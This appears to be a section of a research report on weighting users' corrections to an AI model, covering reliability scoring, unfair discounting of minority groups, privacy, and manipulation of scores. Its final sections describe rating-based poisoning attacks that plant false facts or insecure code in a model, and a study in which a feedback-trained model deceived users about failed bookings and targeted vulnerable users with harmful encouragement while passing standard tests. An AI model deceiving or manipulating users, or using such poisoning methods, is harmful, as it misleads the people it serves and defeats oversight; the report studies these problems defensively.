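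Tρ + (1 − T)(κ − δ)

The agent consults only if this is at least κ. With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.2, an agent that is right 70 percent of the time should consult when T is at least 0.5, and one that is right 85 percent of the time should consult when it is at least 0.8. As in the earlier arithmetic for corrections, a more accurate assistant should need better evidence before it changes its answer.

The researchers then replaced a growing share of the advice with fluent but wrong answers. The table shows the accuracy of one agent, the model Qwen3-14B, on the harder set of tasks.

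| Share of advice replaced | No advice | Advice without scores | BaRe-Mem | Questions on which BaRe-Mem consulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.5 | 69.8 | 76.1 | 90% |
| 50% | 66.5 | 60.4 | 71.6 | 76% |
| 100% | 66.5 | 50.6 | 68.6 | 21% |

When Feng and colleagues kept the scores but made the agent consult on every question, its accuracy eventually fell below what it achieved alone. Scores that only rank advisers don't show whether even the best one is worth trusting. An operator therefore needs to estimate how likely a correction is to be right, as well as rank users.

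Checking the answers to about 170 questions, fewer than 1 percent of the total, was enough to produce a clear gain. Because all six advisers answered each question, this small sample still gave about 170 verdicts on each adviser. Most of the eventual improvement came well before the researchers had checked everything.

Feng and colleagues also used the scores to choose which of several AI workers should handle each part of a task. This worked better than choosing by past success counts, which ignored the kind of question, and it found capable workers sooner. The result suggests that reliability by subject is worth estimating when there is enough data.

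### How user corrections compare

People in all these settings give far more judgments each than a chatbot's users do. If WildChat's users objected as often as those in the LMSYS sample described earlier, WildChat would contain about one correction for every five IP addresses.

| Setting | Judgments per claim | Judgments per person or model | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wullschleger and colleagues | 3 to 51 | 34 to 2,603 | Only to score the methods |
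| Beskorovainyi | 3 to 7 | 375 to 875 | Only to score the methods |
| Ahn, small samples | 5 | 50 | Only to score the methods |
| Huang and colleagues, MultiPref | Several | At least 90 | None |
| Feng and colleagues, sparse checks | 6 | About 170 checked | Used to set the scores |
| Corrections in public chat logs | Usually 0 or 1 | About 0.2 | None without staff checks |

Dawid–Skene's gain of six to seven points doesn't carry over to user corrections. It relies on hundreds of judgments per person and on several people judging each item, and the method's lead disappeared at 50 items per judge. After one checked correction, shrinkage still leaves a user's weight close to a newcomer's. For most users, weighting will therefore give almost the same result as equal counting, and any gain has to come from the few who submit corrections often.

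Other results should hold for corrections too. Weighting helps more when people differ more in accuracy, and users may well differ a lot because nobody selects or trains them. A reliability score that has a low cap, or that rises and falls by fixed amounts with each verdict, will waste much of the evidence, however many corrections an operator collects.

The quick learning in the adviser experiment could carry over if the operator treated each kind of correction, such as visa corrections that cite a source, as one adviser. A few hundred staff checks would then give a usable reliability estimate for each kind, which the operator could apply from a user's first message.

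None of these experiments weighted corrections from an assistant's own users. Duolingo's ranking of learners' reports comes closest, but there is no published figure for its gain from weighting users. An operator could measure the gain by ranking one month's corrections twice, once with user weights and once counting all users equally, and having staff check the top of both lists. With 1,000 corrections checked from each list, an increase in the share that are valid from 15 to 20 percent would be about three standard errors, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance.

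## How weighting can discount a group's valid corrections

Weighting improves accuracy when low scores come from mistakes. But some users score low because they belong to a group that consistently disagrees with the majority for valid reasons. Scoring users by agreement treats that disagreement as error.

### Accurate users with low scores

Suppose 80 percent of an assistant's users live on a mainland and 20 percent on islands that have some fees, rules and words of their own. Each claim has two possible answers, and 90 percent of the time, users pick the one that is right where they live. On 30 percent of claims, the islands and the mainland have different right answers. The operator treats the consensus as the truth, and the consensus is nearly always the mainland answer.

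An islander agrees with the mainland answer on 90 percent of the shared claims and 10 percent of the others, so the islander's measured accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The log-odds weight for that accuracy also happens to be 0.66, while a mainlander's is 2.20. The islander's vote therefore counts less than a third as much on every claim, including the 70 percent where the two groups are equally accurate. If one islander and one mainlander disagree about a shared claim, each is equally likely to be right, but the weighted rule gives the mainlander's answer a probability of 0.82.

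Corrections lose even more than votes because their value depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. Suppose an islander matches the careful user from earlier sections, correcting 30 percent of wrong answers and 1 percent of right ones. When the assistant gives the mainland answer to an island question, this user corrects it 30 percent of the time, and the operator records each correction as a false alarm. The measured false-alarm rate rises from 1 percent to 9.7 percent. The measured hit rate falls to 21.3 percent, because some answers that are wrong on the mainland are right on the islands. The last column below shows the operator's estimate of the probability that this user's correction of a shared claim is valid, if 5 percent of the assistant's answers are wrong.

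| Share of claims on which the right answers differ | Agreement with consensus | Weight of a vote | Estimated chance that a correction is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.61 |
| 5% | 0.86 | 1.82 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.52 | 0.27 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.05 |

The last column should be 0.61 in every row. A difference on one claim in twenty barely affects a vote's weight, but it is enough to make the operator think this user's corrections are more often wrong than right.

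### Low scores that reinforce themselves

Suppose three islanders agree about a claim concerning the island ferry and one mainlander disagrees. The islanders' combined weight is 1.99 and the mainlander's is 2.20, so the mainlander's judgment prevails. The operator then records another mistake for each islander. If each islander's score came from 66 agreements in 100 claims, twenty more claims like this one would lower it to 66 in 120, or 0.55. Each islander's weight would fall to 0.20, and it would take eleven islanders to outvote one mainlander. Under equal counting, the islanders would have won those twenty claims and their scores would have risen to 0.72.

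The EM algorithm can do this within a single dataset, because each round estimates the answers using the previous round's weights. Selective checking does it over months, because an operator who rarely checks low scorers rarely discovers that they were right. Training adds another loop if the operator trains the assistant on weighted corrections and later uses a related model to check new ones, because that model will tend to reject the islanders' corrections too. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, warns of a similar loop in which models learn from data that earlier versions of themselves approved.

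People also adapt to how their answers are treated. The review describes paid labellers who give the answer they think the client wants, because disagreeing could cost them money. Chatbot users aren't paid, but islanders who see that their corrections change nothing may stop sending them. The remaining data would then show less disagreement than there is.

### Three explanations for the same data

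The islanders' 66 percent agreement has at least three possible explanations. In the example, each answer is valid in its own place. The islanders could instead be better informed, perhaps because the ferry timetable changed and only the passengers noticed. They could also be wrong, perhaps because many of them read the wrong deadline in the island newspaper.

| Explanation | Islanders' accuracy | Mainlanders' accuracy | What the assistant should answer on disputed claims |
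|---|---|---|---|
| One true answer, which the islanders know better | 0.90 | 0.66 | The islanders' answer |
| Two valid answers | 0.90 | 0.90 | Whichever applies to the person asking |
| The islanders are more often mistaken | 0.66 | 0.90 | The mainlanders' answer |

In all three cases, each islander gives one answer to a disputed claim 90 percent of the time, and each mainlander gives the other answer 90 percent of the time. Any given table of answers therefore has the same probability under all three explanations. No method based only on who agreed with whom can distinguish between them, even with more answers.

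Agreement data can still show that there are two blocs. Two islanders agree on 82 percent of claims, while an islander and a mainlander agree on 63 percent. The Dawid–Skene model does not represent blocs, so it will normally settle on the third explanation because there are more mainlanders.

Munir and colleagues say that statistical models of this kind misclassify legitimate disagreement as error. That criticism is fair when both answers are valid, but treating an error as legitimate disagreement is also a mistake. If the island newspaper misprinted a national deadline, an assistant that respected the islanders' answer would make them miss it.

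Checking outside evidence can distinguish between the explanations if the reviewer consults the right source. The ferry company's current timetable would show that one side is right, and a fee schedule with separate columns for the islands would show that both are. A reviewer who checked only the mainland schedule would confirm the consensus and leave the islanders' scores low.

A single weight is inaccurate even when the islanders are mistaken about the disputed claims. A score of 0.66 is too low for their corrections on shared claims, which are right 90 percent of the time, and much too high for those on disputed claims, which are right only 10 percent of the time.

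### Whose judgments majority labels reflect

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, measured how well majority labels represent individual labellers. For three public datasets of hate speech, sentiment and emotion judgements, they calculated Cohen's kappa between each person's labels and the majority's. For joy, the majority label matched most people about equally well, but for disgust, 27 of the 82 labellers had a kappa below 0.3. For sentiment, more than 450 of the 1,481 labellers had very low agreement with the majority.

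Some of these people may have been careless. Prabhakaran and colleagues compared groups within the sentiment data to see whether background played a part. White labellers had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black labellers 0.37 (p = 0.03). Differences by gender and political affiliation were not statistically significant.

The racial gap is small compared with the variation inside each group, where the standard deviation was about 0.26. The test also uses about 2,390 observations from 1,481 labellers, so the p-value may be too low. The study is good evidence that majority labels leave out many individuals, but only modest evidence that they leave out one racial group more than another.

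Groups can also differ in what they consider harmful. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) trained a model on each demographic group's safety labels and compared it with a model trained on the majority's labels. For most groups, it found rules that marked some items as unsafe that the majority had called safe. A system trained on the majority's labels would not learn those rules.

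### Separating disagreement from carelessness

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, extend MACE, the model of careless workers described earlier, so that each group can have its own right answer. If T is the right answer to claim i for user j's group, then

probability that user j answers l = tⱼ[l = T] + (1 − tⱼ)gⱼ(l)

As in MACE, tⱼ is how often the user tries and gⱼ is what they choose when they don't. MACE has one T per claim, while NUTMEG has one per group for each claim. In the island example, NUTMEG could therefore learn that islanders and mainlanders take equal care.

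Ivey and colleagues tested it on simulated data, where they knew the right answers. They created 150 labellers, 80 percent in a majority group and 20 percent in a minority, and 500 items with two possible labels. Each item received five labels. They varied the share of items on which the groups truly disagreed from none to all, and the average rate of random answers from 0 to 25 percent.

As the groups disagreed more, majority voting, Dawid–Skene, MACE and two other standard models became steadily worse at recovering the minority's answers. NUTMEG recovered most of the answers for both groups. Its estimates of how careful each labeller was correlated with the true values at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE. An operator using MACE could therefore mistake good labellers for bad ones.

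The minority's answers were still harder to recover. With five labels per item and a 20 percent minority, about a third of the items have no label from the minority. Raising the rate of random answers from 0 to 25 percent lowered accuracy for the minority by about 4 percent on average. In a second experiment, in which the groups disagreed on a fifth of the items, NUTMEG needed five labels per item to reach 92 percent accuracy for a group that made up 30 percent of labellers, and more than 15 for a group that made up 10 percent. By comparison, a disputed claim in a chatbot's logs usually has only one correction.

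The simulation also matches the model's main assumption, that each group has one right answer and its careful members always give it, but real groups are less uniform. Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers on real judgments of politeness and offensiveness, then compared their predictions with the labels of people who had not contributed to the training data. For politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted better than those trained on the alternatives. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly, apparently because people's views varied a lot within groups.

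For factual corrections, a bigger problem is that NUTMEG assumes the second explanation in the table above. If many islanders repeat the newspaper's mistake, NUTMEG will record the wrong deadline as the right answer for islanders. It is useful for finding claims on which groups differ, but the operator must still check those claims.

### Filters that remove dissenters

Many labelling projects remove the lowest scorers, which sets their weight to zero. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested how this affects tasks on which honest people disagree. They needed datasets that still contained the answers of known spammers, and found two among the 22 they considered. In DICES-350, 123 people rated the same 350 items for harmful language, and the dataset's creators had marked 19 of them as spammers. The other was a survey of 207 crowd workers, 40 of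 them spammers, about their working experiences.

Fleisig and colleagues scored everyone with MACE, average pairwise agreement, and CrowdTruth, which also uses agreement but allows for ambiguous items. They then removed increasing numbers of the lowest scorers. On DICES-350, MACE and pairwise agreement identified spammers best when they removed only 2 to 4 percent of people. On the survey, no method did better than removing nobody. Removing more people moved the average answers away from those of the honest participants. Most of the filters also reduced the variety of opinion in the data, CrowdTruth most of all.

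The methods failed partly because they are based on the assumption that spammers answer at random. Most of the real spammers were statistically indistinguishable from honest labellers, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. Someone who always picks the most common answer agrees with other people more often than an honest person with an unusual view does. In tests with artificial spammers, all the methods handled random answers well, but pairwise agreement and CrowdTruth missed spammers who always gave the most common answer.

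There are only two datasets, and both concern opinions or personal experience instead of checkable facts. The problem should still carry over to corrections whenever the operator scores users by agreement, because a user who repeats popular objections will score higher than one who reports something few people know. Fleisig and colleagues suggest adding evidence from outside the answers, such as time spent on the task or results on test questions with known answers.

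### When a group is the subject of the claims

Labels about a group's members can also harm the group, whoever supplies them. Lazier, Thirmuruganathan and Anahideh studied this in *Fairness and Bias in Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2023), using a dataset in which crowd workers predicted whether each of 1,000 criminal defendants would reoffend. Twenty workers judged each defendant. The researchers measured accuracy and the gap between groups of defendants in how often the combined labels predicted reoffending.

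| Method | Accuracy | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 65.8% | 16.6 points |
| Dawid–Skene | 66.3% | 18.3 points |
| Raykar and colleagues' model | 66.4% | 18.4 points |

Weighting increased the number of defendants judged correctly by five or six per 1,000 and slightly widened the gap. These differences are small, and a gap isn't necessarily an error, since the groups may reoffend at different rates. But the results show that methods designed to find accurate workers don't necessarily reduce bias. Removing the workers with the largest gaps didn't work either. Overall accuracy fell because many of them were otherwise accurate, and some defendants were left with no judgments.

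Singer and colleagues prove when majority voting makes a shared bias worse. Suppose nine labellers each say "yes" to 50 percent of items about one group and 55 percent of items about another. If they vote independently, the majority says "yes" to 50 percent of the first and 62 percent of the second, so the gap grows from 5 points to 12. In general,

gap of the majority vote ≤ 0.47 × (sum of the labellers' gaps)/√V

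V is the smaller of the two groups' variances in the number of "yes" votes. Here the limit is 14 points. If everyone is biased in the same direction, the limit grows with the square root of the number of labellers.

In their simulation, majority voting amplified the bias when there were fewer than 15 labellers. The simulation is weaker evidence than the proof because the right answers in it were half "yes" and half "no" for both groups, and the labellers erred equally in both directions, so on average no labeller had a gap to amplify. The amplification may have come from chance or from the rule that counted ties as "yes".

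A larger crowd solves the problem if errors are independent and enough labellers are right more than half the time on both kinds of item. As the crowd grows, the consensus approaches the truth exponentially fast, and the gap in the consensus approaches the true gap. If the labellers' accuracies are known, a weighted vote needs only enough labellers whose accuracy is above or below one half, because it can reverse the votes of those who are usually wrong. When Singer and colleagues simulated labellers who were mostly wrong, the weighted vote recovered as the crowd grew, but the majority vote did not.

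Adding voters doesn't help the islanders when they know better than the mainlanders. On claims about the islands, mainlanders are right 10 percent of the time and islanders 90 percent, so a randomly chosen user is right 26 percent of the time. The right answer wins an equally weighted vote 11 percent of the time with five voters and 0.5 percent of the time with 25. Weighting could count the mainlanders' votes as evidence against the answers they chose, but only if the operator already knew how often they were wrong about the islands.

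Singer and colleagues also propose a fix, FairCrowd, which can be applied after any method that gives each item a probability of being a "yes". Normally an item is labeled "yes" if its probability is above 0.5. FairCrowd raises this threshold for items about one group and lowers it for items about the other, moving both only as far as needed to bring the gap below a chosen limit. It randomly labels items that fall exactly on a threshold.

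Reversing labels loses more right answers when the original labels were more likely to be right. A label with a 55 percent chance of being right has a 45 percent chance after it is reversed, so reversing 100 such labels loses about ten right answers. Reversing 100 labels with a 90 percent chance would lose about 80. In the paper's experiments, a tighter limit generally lowered the F1 score, but with majority voting on the reoffending data, the score stayed stable at every limit.

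FairCrowd aims for equal rates of "yes", which is a poor target for corrections. If the assistant makes more mistakes about the islands, the operator should accept more corrections about them. A better target would be to accept the same share of *valid* corrections about each place. Singer and colleagues chose equal rates partly because equal rates can be measured without knowing the right answers. To measure the share of valid corrections accepted, staff would have to check some of the corrections.

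### The moral objection

Fricker's *Testimonial Injustice* (2007) describes a speaker who gets less credibility than they deserve because of the hearer's prejudice. Her central case is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whose truthful testimony the jurors reject because of their racism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice*, the prejudice that matters most concerns the speaker's social identity.

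The islanders' low weight partly resembles this. On shared claims, their corrections are as good as evidence from someone who is right 90 percent of the time, but the operator treats them as right 66 percent of the time. The discount also applies across subjects, as racial and gender prejudices do in Fricker's account. But the low weight doesn't come from prejudice, because the calculation behind it contains no information about who lives where.

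It seems better to say that the islanders suffer an undeserved loss of credibility, though at first nobody is prejudiced against them. The lack of prejudice changes who is to blame more than it changes the harm. An operator who has seen evidence of the problem and keeps the same scores has a much weaker excuse. The objection also depends on which explanation is true. If the islanders are mistaken about a deadline, giving their answer little credibility on that claim does them no injustice.

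Equal counting also harms people. In the earlier example with one strong user and two weaker ones, it gave the wrong answer about twice as often as weighting. The extra wrong answers harm anyone who acts on them, including islanders, who also ask about shared subjects. On disputed claims, the islanders' answers would still lose under equal counting, because mainlanders outnumber them four to one. The moral objection is therefore a better argument for fixing the scores than for giving them up.

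### Fixing the scores

The most direct fix is to estimate reliability separately by subject. If the operator keeps one score for shared subjects and another for island subjects, an islander's weight on shared claims returns to 2.20. Staff should score the island subjects against island sources. Splitting the scores leaves less data for each. A user with 40 checked corrections, 30 percent of them about the islands, has 28 for one score and 12 for the other, so the operator needs to shrink both scores towards the average for their subject.

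Estimating reliability by group is riskier. If the islanders had a poor record, a group average would give a low starting score to an islander who had never made the common mistake. The operator can use a group's record to find subjects that need checking, but lower a user's weight only because of that user's own checked corrections.

Another option is to score people by whether they are consistent with themselves. *ARTICLE* (Dutta, Pandita and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model, Mistral-7B, ten of a labeller's judgments on offensive speech and uses it to predict the rest. If the predictions are poor, the method removes the labeller as inconsistent. It can therefore keep a labeller whose views are unusual but consistent.

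Mistral predicted the views of Democrats, Republicans and Independents better after this filter than after filtering with CrowdTruth. The F1 score rose by about 0.03 on one dataset and by 0.10 to 0.17 on another. Part of this gain comes from the design of the test, because the same model selected whom to remove and then predicted the views of those who remained. Consistency is also weak evidence that someone is right about facts, since a person who always relies on last year's notice is perfectly consistent even when the notice is out of date. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet reliably tell justified disagreement from real inconsistency.

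A floor on weights limits the damage from scores that are wrong for unknown reasons. Suppose no one's weight can fall below 1.2, the weight of a newcomer's correction in the earlier example. Two islanders then have a combined weight of 2.4 and can outvote one mainlander, which took four islanders without the floor. But the floor also raises the weight of people who deserve a low score. Someone who guesses at random should have a weight of zero, but the floor treats them as right 77 percent of the time. Floors are therefore better suited to choosing which corrections staff check, where a bad weight wastes a few minutes, than to changing the assistant's answers automatically.

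Audits can show whether the scores are causing valid corrections to be overlooked. Staff check corrections that the weights ranked low and compare the share that proves valid for different places or subjects. A simple random sample can miss the problem. Suppose a tenth of the low-ranked corrections concern a group of islands, and 15 percent of those are valid, compared with 9 percent of the rest. Among 800 randomly chosen corrections, about 80 would concern the islands, and the difference would be about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance. If staff instead checked 400 about the islands and 400 others, the difference would be about 2.6 standard errors.

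*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found the same advantage in simulations. Its method directs human labelling towards a minority group on which a language model makes more errors. This gave more precise estimates for the minority than uniform sampling, especially when the labelling budget or the minority was small. Uniform sampling was slightly better for the majority.

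Finally, the operator can record the disagreement instead of forcing a single answer. If a check shows that the fee depends on where a person lives, the assistant should ask where the user lives or give both fees. If staff haven't checked yet, it can say that some users on the islands report a different fee and link to the official schedule. Neither response requires the operator to estimate how reliable islanders are. When there is no fact to check, such as whether a sentence is polite, the operator can train on the range of answers people gave.

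### The privacy cost

Some of these remedies require knowing who belongs to which group. Ivey and colleagues accept that NUTMEG could lead to more collection of personal data, but think better representation of groups' views outweighs this risk. That is reasonable for paid labellers who fill in a questionnaire for one project, but less convincing for a chatbot, whose operator would be adding race, religion or politics to an account that already holds years of private conversations.

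Researchers often lack demographic information about labellers. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined descriptions of 2,667 labelling tasks in language research and found that papers often omitted these details. They recommend reporting relevant backgrounds for subjective tasks, but warn against pressing researchers to collect sensitive data when it is unnecessary or unsafe.

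Inferring groups from behaviour removes the need for a questionnaire but still raises the privacy problem. Ivey and colleagues suggest grouping labellers by how they answer, though they did not test it. If a cluster of users all correct answers about the same religious festival, the cluster reveals nearly as much about them as a form would, without their consent.

Prabhakaran and colleagues left groups with fewer than 50 members out of their comparison, including four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander labellers, two Middle Eastern labellers and one non-binary labeller. Groups this small are the easiest to outvote, and their members are the easiest to identify. No audit could reliably measure how weighting affects them, so collecting their details would expose them without protecting them much.

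For factual corrections, the operator can often audit the weighting without knowing users' group membership by sorting claims instead of people. For example, it can identify corrections about island fees without knowing which users live on the islands. When the disagreement depends on who people are, the operator can ask a sample of volunteers about their group membership, store their answers separately from their accounts, use them only for the audit and delete them afterwards. Group membership should not be used to set the weights, because every user would then have to disclose it.

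## How users can manipulate their reliability scores

Users can get high reliability scores that they don't deserve. When a score decides how much a correction counts, anyone who wants the assistant to give a particular answer has a reason to raise their score, and that is often easier than being right. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of drivers who falsely report heavy traffic to the navigation app Waze so that other people avoid their road. Similarly, a hotel might want a travel assistant to say that the hotel across the street has closed.

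### Earning trust and spending it

Reliability scores are based on the assumption that a user's next correction will resemble their past ones. Suppose a user corrects 50 trivial mistakes, such as misspelt names, and staff or software confirm every correction. With the Beta(3, 17) prior from earlier sections, the user's score rises from 0.15 to 53/70, or 0.76. The user then sends ten false corrections about the rival hotel. Staff reject all ten, but the score falls only to 53/80, or 0.66.

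| Record | Score | Next correction multiplies the odds of an error by |
|---|---|---|
| New account | 0.15 | 3.4 |
| 50 confirmed | 0.76 | 59 |
| 50 confirmed, then 10 rejected | 0.66 | 37 |
| 50 confirmed, then 36 rejected | 0.50 | 19 |
| 50 confirmed, then 283 rejected | 0.15 | 3.4 |

The last column again assumes that 5 percent of the assistant's answers are wrong.

This user also benefits because software can confirm a misspelling at once, while a false report about a hotel may wait for a random audit. If staff check 5 percent of such reports, the user can send about 720 false ones before 36 rejections bring the score down to 0.5. Instead of searching for mistakes, the user may be able to talk the assistant into one and then correct it. Operators should therefore give credit only for errors that the assistant repeats when someone else asks the same question.

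The formula ignores the order of the verdicts, which can reveal manipulation. Someone whose corrections really were right 76 percent of the time would get ten in a row wrong less than once in a million tries. A simple check for long runs of rejections would catch this manipulation, but not if the user kept mixing easy corrections with false ones.

### Echoing, exaggerating and starting again

If the operator scores users by agreement, a manipulator doesn't have to be right at all. They only have to guess what most people will say. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, describe a widely used method for numerical ratings that gives each worker the weight

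log(total distance of all workers from the consensus / this worker's distance)

With 38 equally accurate workers, each gets a weight of log 38, or 3.6. A worker whose distance from the consensus is a hundredth of everyone else's gets a weight of 8.2, and so counts as much as 2.3 ordinary workers.

Users can also exaggerate their ratings. Suppose four people think an answer deserves 6 out of 10 and a fifth thinks it deserves 4. If the fifth person reports 0 instead of 4, the average falls from 5.6 to 4.8, which is closer to what that person wanted, while the median stays at 6.

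Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study this problem in models trained on several people's preferences. They prove that a single labeller who misreports can, in the worst case, make one existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad. They also prove that with k labellers, any method under which nobody ever gains by misreporting can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. The proof uses a voting theorem, by which any rule that nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

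Their compromise takes the median of the labellers' estimated preferences on each feature of an answer. Under some extra assumptions, the gain from misreporting then shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples each person labels. The impossibility result concerns tastes, which nobody can check, so it is less of an obstacle for factual corrections, where the operator can look up the fee.

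Finally, a user with a bad record can abandon it. Someone whose first ten corrections all proved wrong has a score of 3/30, or 0.10, and can return to 0.15 by opening a new account. A score below a newcomer's therefore has no lasting effect on anyone willing to do that. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models many players who meet at random, can change identities and sometimes make mistakes. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement can sustain significantly more cooperation. In their model, letting people change names freely therefore means that honest newcomers are treated poorly too.

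### Attacks on weighted votes

Weighting defends well against crude attacks. Tahmasebian and colleagues added malicious workers to two real datasets of yes/no questions and compared majority voting with several weighted methods. When the attackers always gave the wrong answer, the accuracy of majority voting fell almost in proportion to their number. Dawid–Skene resisted small numbers of attackers because it learned to give their answers less weight, and its accuracy collapsed only when they made up 40 to 50 percent of workers.

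The ranking reversed when the attackers answered honestly except on a few chosen questions. Dawid–Skene kept its high overall accuracy but lost more accuracy on the chosen questions than the other methods did. A small example shows why. Three honest users are each right 80 percent of the time on questions with two possible answers. Two attackers are right on 95 percent of the questions and give the same false answer on the other 5 percent. The log-odds weights are 1.39 for each honest user and 2.94 for each attacker, so the attackers win every targeted question by 5.9 to 4.2, even if all the honest users are right. If every user counted equally, the honest users would win whenever all three were right, which is 51 percent of the time.

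The operator may not notice anything wrong. A majority vote of the three honest users alone would be right 90 percent of the time, but the weighted vote that includes the attackers is right 95 percent of the time, because the attackers answer honestly on everything they don't care about. Tahmasebian and colleagues also found in their data that overall accuracy rose as the number of such attackers grew.

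More sophisticated attackers choose which items to lie about. *Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack by malicious workers who know the method and everyone else's answers. They agree with the others on items they can't overturn, which raises their Dawid–Skene reliability, and lie where the vote is close. In a dataset of 2,134 photographs of smiles, two such workers joined 64 normal ones. With 250 labels each, they changed the result for more than 10 percent of the photographs, or over 210.

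These figures overstate the harm somewhat because, as Tahmasebian and colleagues point out, the changed labels include some that were wrong before the attack and right after it. The harm also depends heavily on the number of labels per item. The smile photographs had about eight labels each. In a dataset with 20 labels per item, the attack changed no more than about 2 percent of results, even when 27 percent of workers were malicious. User corrections are especially vulnerable because most disputed claims have only one correction, so there are no honest answers to outvote a false one.

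Weighted averages of numerical ratings are open to similar attacks. Fang and colleagues made 10 percent of workers malicious in a task of rating the sentiment of texts from −100 to 100, which raised the average squared error to 93.69, or a typical miss of about 10 points. They propose either splitting the workers into groups and taking the median of the groups' weighted averages, or removing workers who have an unusually large influence on the result. Both defences substantially reduced the error.

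Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, tested trust weights in a simulated network where five small models score other models' answers. An evaluator's weight grew whenever its score was within half the scale of the consensus. This test is so lenient that many weights could rise to the cap, the same fault as in Beskorovainyi's points system. With 80 percent of evaluators malicious, the trust-weighted average did no better than a plain average under any of four attacks. The median was steadier when attackers added noise or lied only occasionally. It did slightly worse when they all pushed scores the same way, as expected when attackers are the majority.

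### Filters that learn from the outcome

Community Notes, the system that X uses to attach volunteers' notes to misleading posts, has a more elaborate defence. Volunteers rate proposed notes, and an algorithm models each rating as

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + rater's leaning × note's leaning

The algorithm publishes a note only if its estimated helpfulness is above 0.4 and it doesn't lean too far to one side, so a note needs support from people who usually disagree. The algorithm also drops raters when fewer than two thirds of their ratings match the final outcomes.

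Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. Some raters behaved honestly except that they marked helpful notes as unhelpful. The code filters out raters whose ratings don't match the results closely enough, and it removed most of these raters while they were fewer than about 10 percent of the total. At about 12 percent, they had changed so many results that their ratings matched, so the filter stopped removing them and no helpful notes were published.

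Raters who attacked only notes leaning one way could block all of those notes if they made up about 20 percent of raters, and other notes were unaffected. When the honest raters were polarised or mostly rated one side's notes, as few as 5 percent could block nearly all the targeted notes. The exact thresholds may not apply to X, because the raters were simulated and the algorithm failed to publish 30 to 40 percent of helpful notes even without an attack. But the same weakness affects any score that an operator calculates from outcomes the scored users help to decide.

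Truong and colleagues also found that as the attack grew, the share of targeted notes that the algorithm published fell from about 20 percent to 1 percent. An operator could treat a sudden change in the share of corrections it accepts about a subject or company as a warning sign.

### False facts from one user's ratings

Ratings can influence an assistant even more directly than corrections if the operator trains it on them. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested what someone with an ordinary account could do just by writing messages and rating the replies. The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them malicious. The model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 5 percent of multiple-choice questions before the attack and in 51 to 65 percent afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a general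 knowledge test barely changed, so a routine check of the model's abilities would not have revealed the attack.

The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose a false financial news story 73 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent without malicious ratings. Honest users' ratings dilute the attack less than their number would suggest, probably because they are about other things.

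The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. On the invented animal and the financial news, the model mostly gave its normal answers unless the number of malicious ratings was very high. With 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16 percent of the time. Computer code was the exception, as 200 malicious ratings led the model to use a known insecure setting in 60 percent of its programs. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact. They also say that a second training method gave comparable results, but they report effects of only 11 percent in multiple choice and 5 percent in open answers. They did not test commercial systems, which may filter ratings before training.

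Reliability weights would help only partly, because if a newcomer's rating counted a fifth as much as a trusted user's, the attacker could send five times as many. Limiting each account to one rating per claim would work better against a single user, since 200 ratings about the same animal would count as one.

### When the model learns to win users over

A model can also manipulate its users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users discussed temptations such as drug use with the model as they might with a therapist. Most rewarded sensible advice, but some rewarded encouragement. When only 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their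 background and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else proper advice.

The researchers tried to fix this by mixing in safety training data, which had little effect even when it made up 75 percent of the total. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. That often helped, but in a flight-booking setting the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change in the trained models. The users were simulated, so the study doesn't show how common such users are in reality.

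Giving the 2 percent less weight would probably not solve the problem. Because the model can tell them apart from other users, it can win their approval without losing anyone else's. The behavior that earns the most thumbs-ups from them is still the most rewarded, even if each thumbs-up counts a tenth as much. A lower weight slows the learning and gives safety training a better chance of outweighing it, but only a weight of zero removes the incentive.

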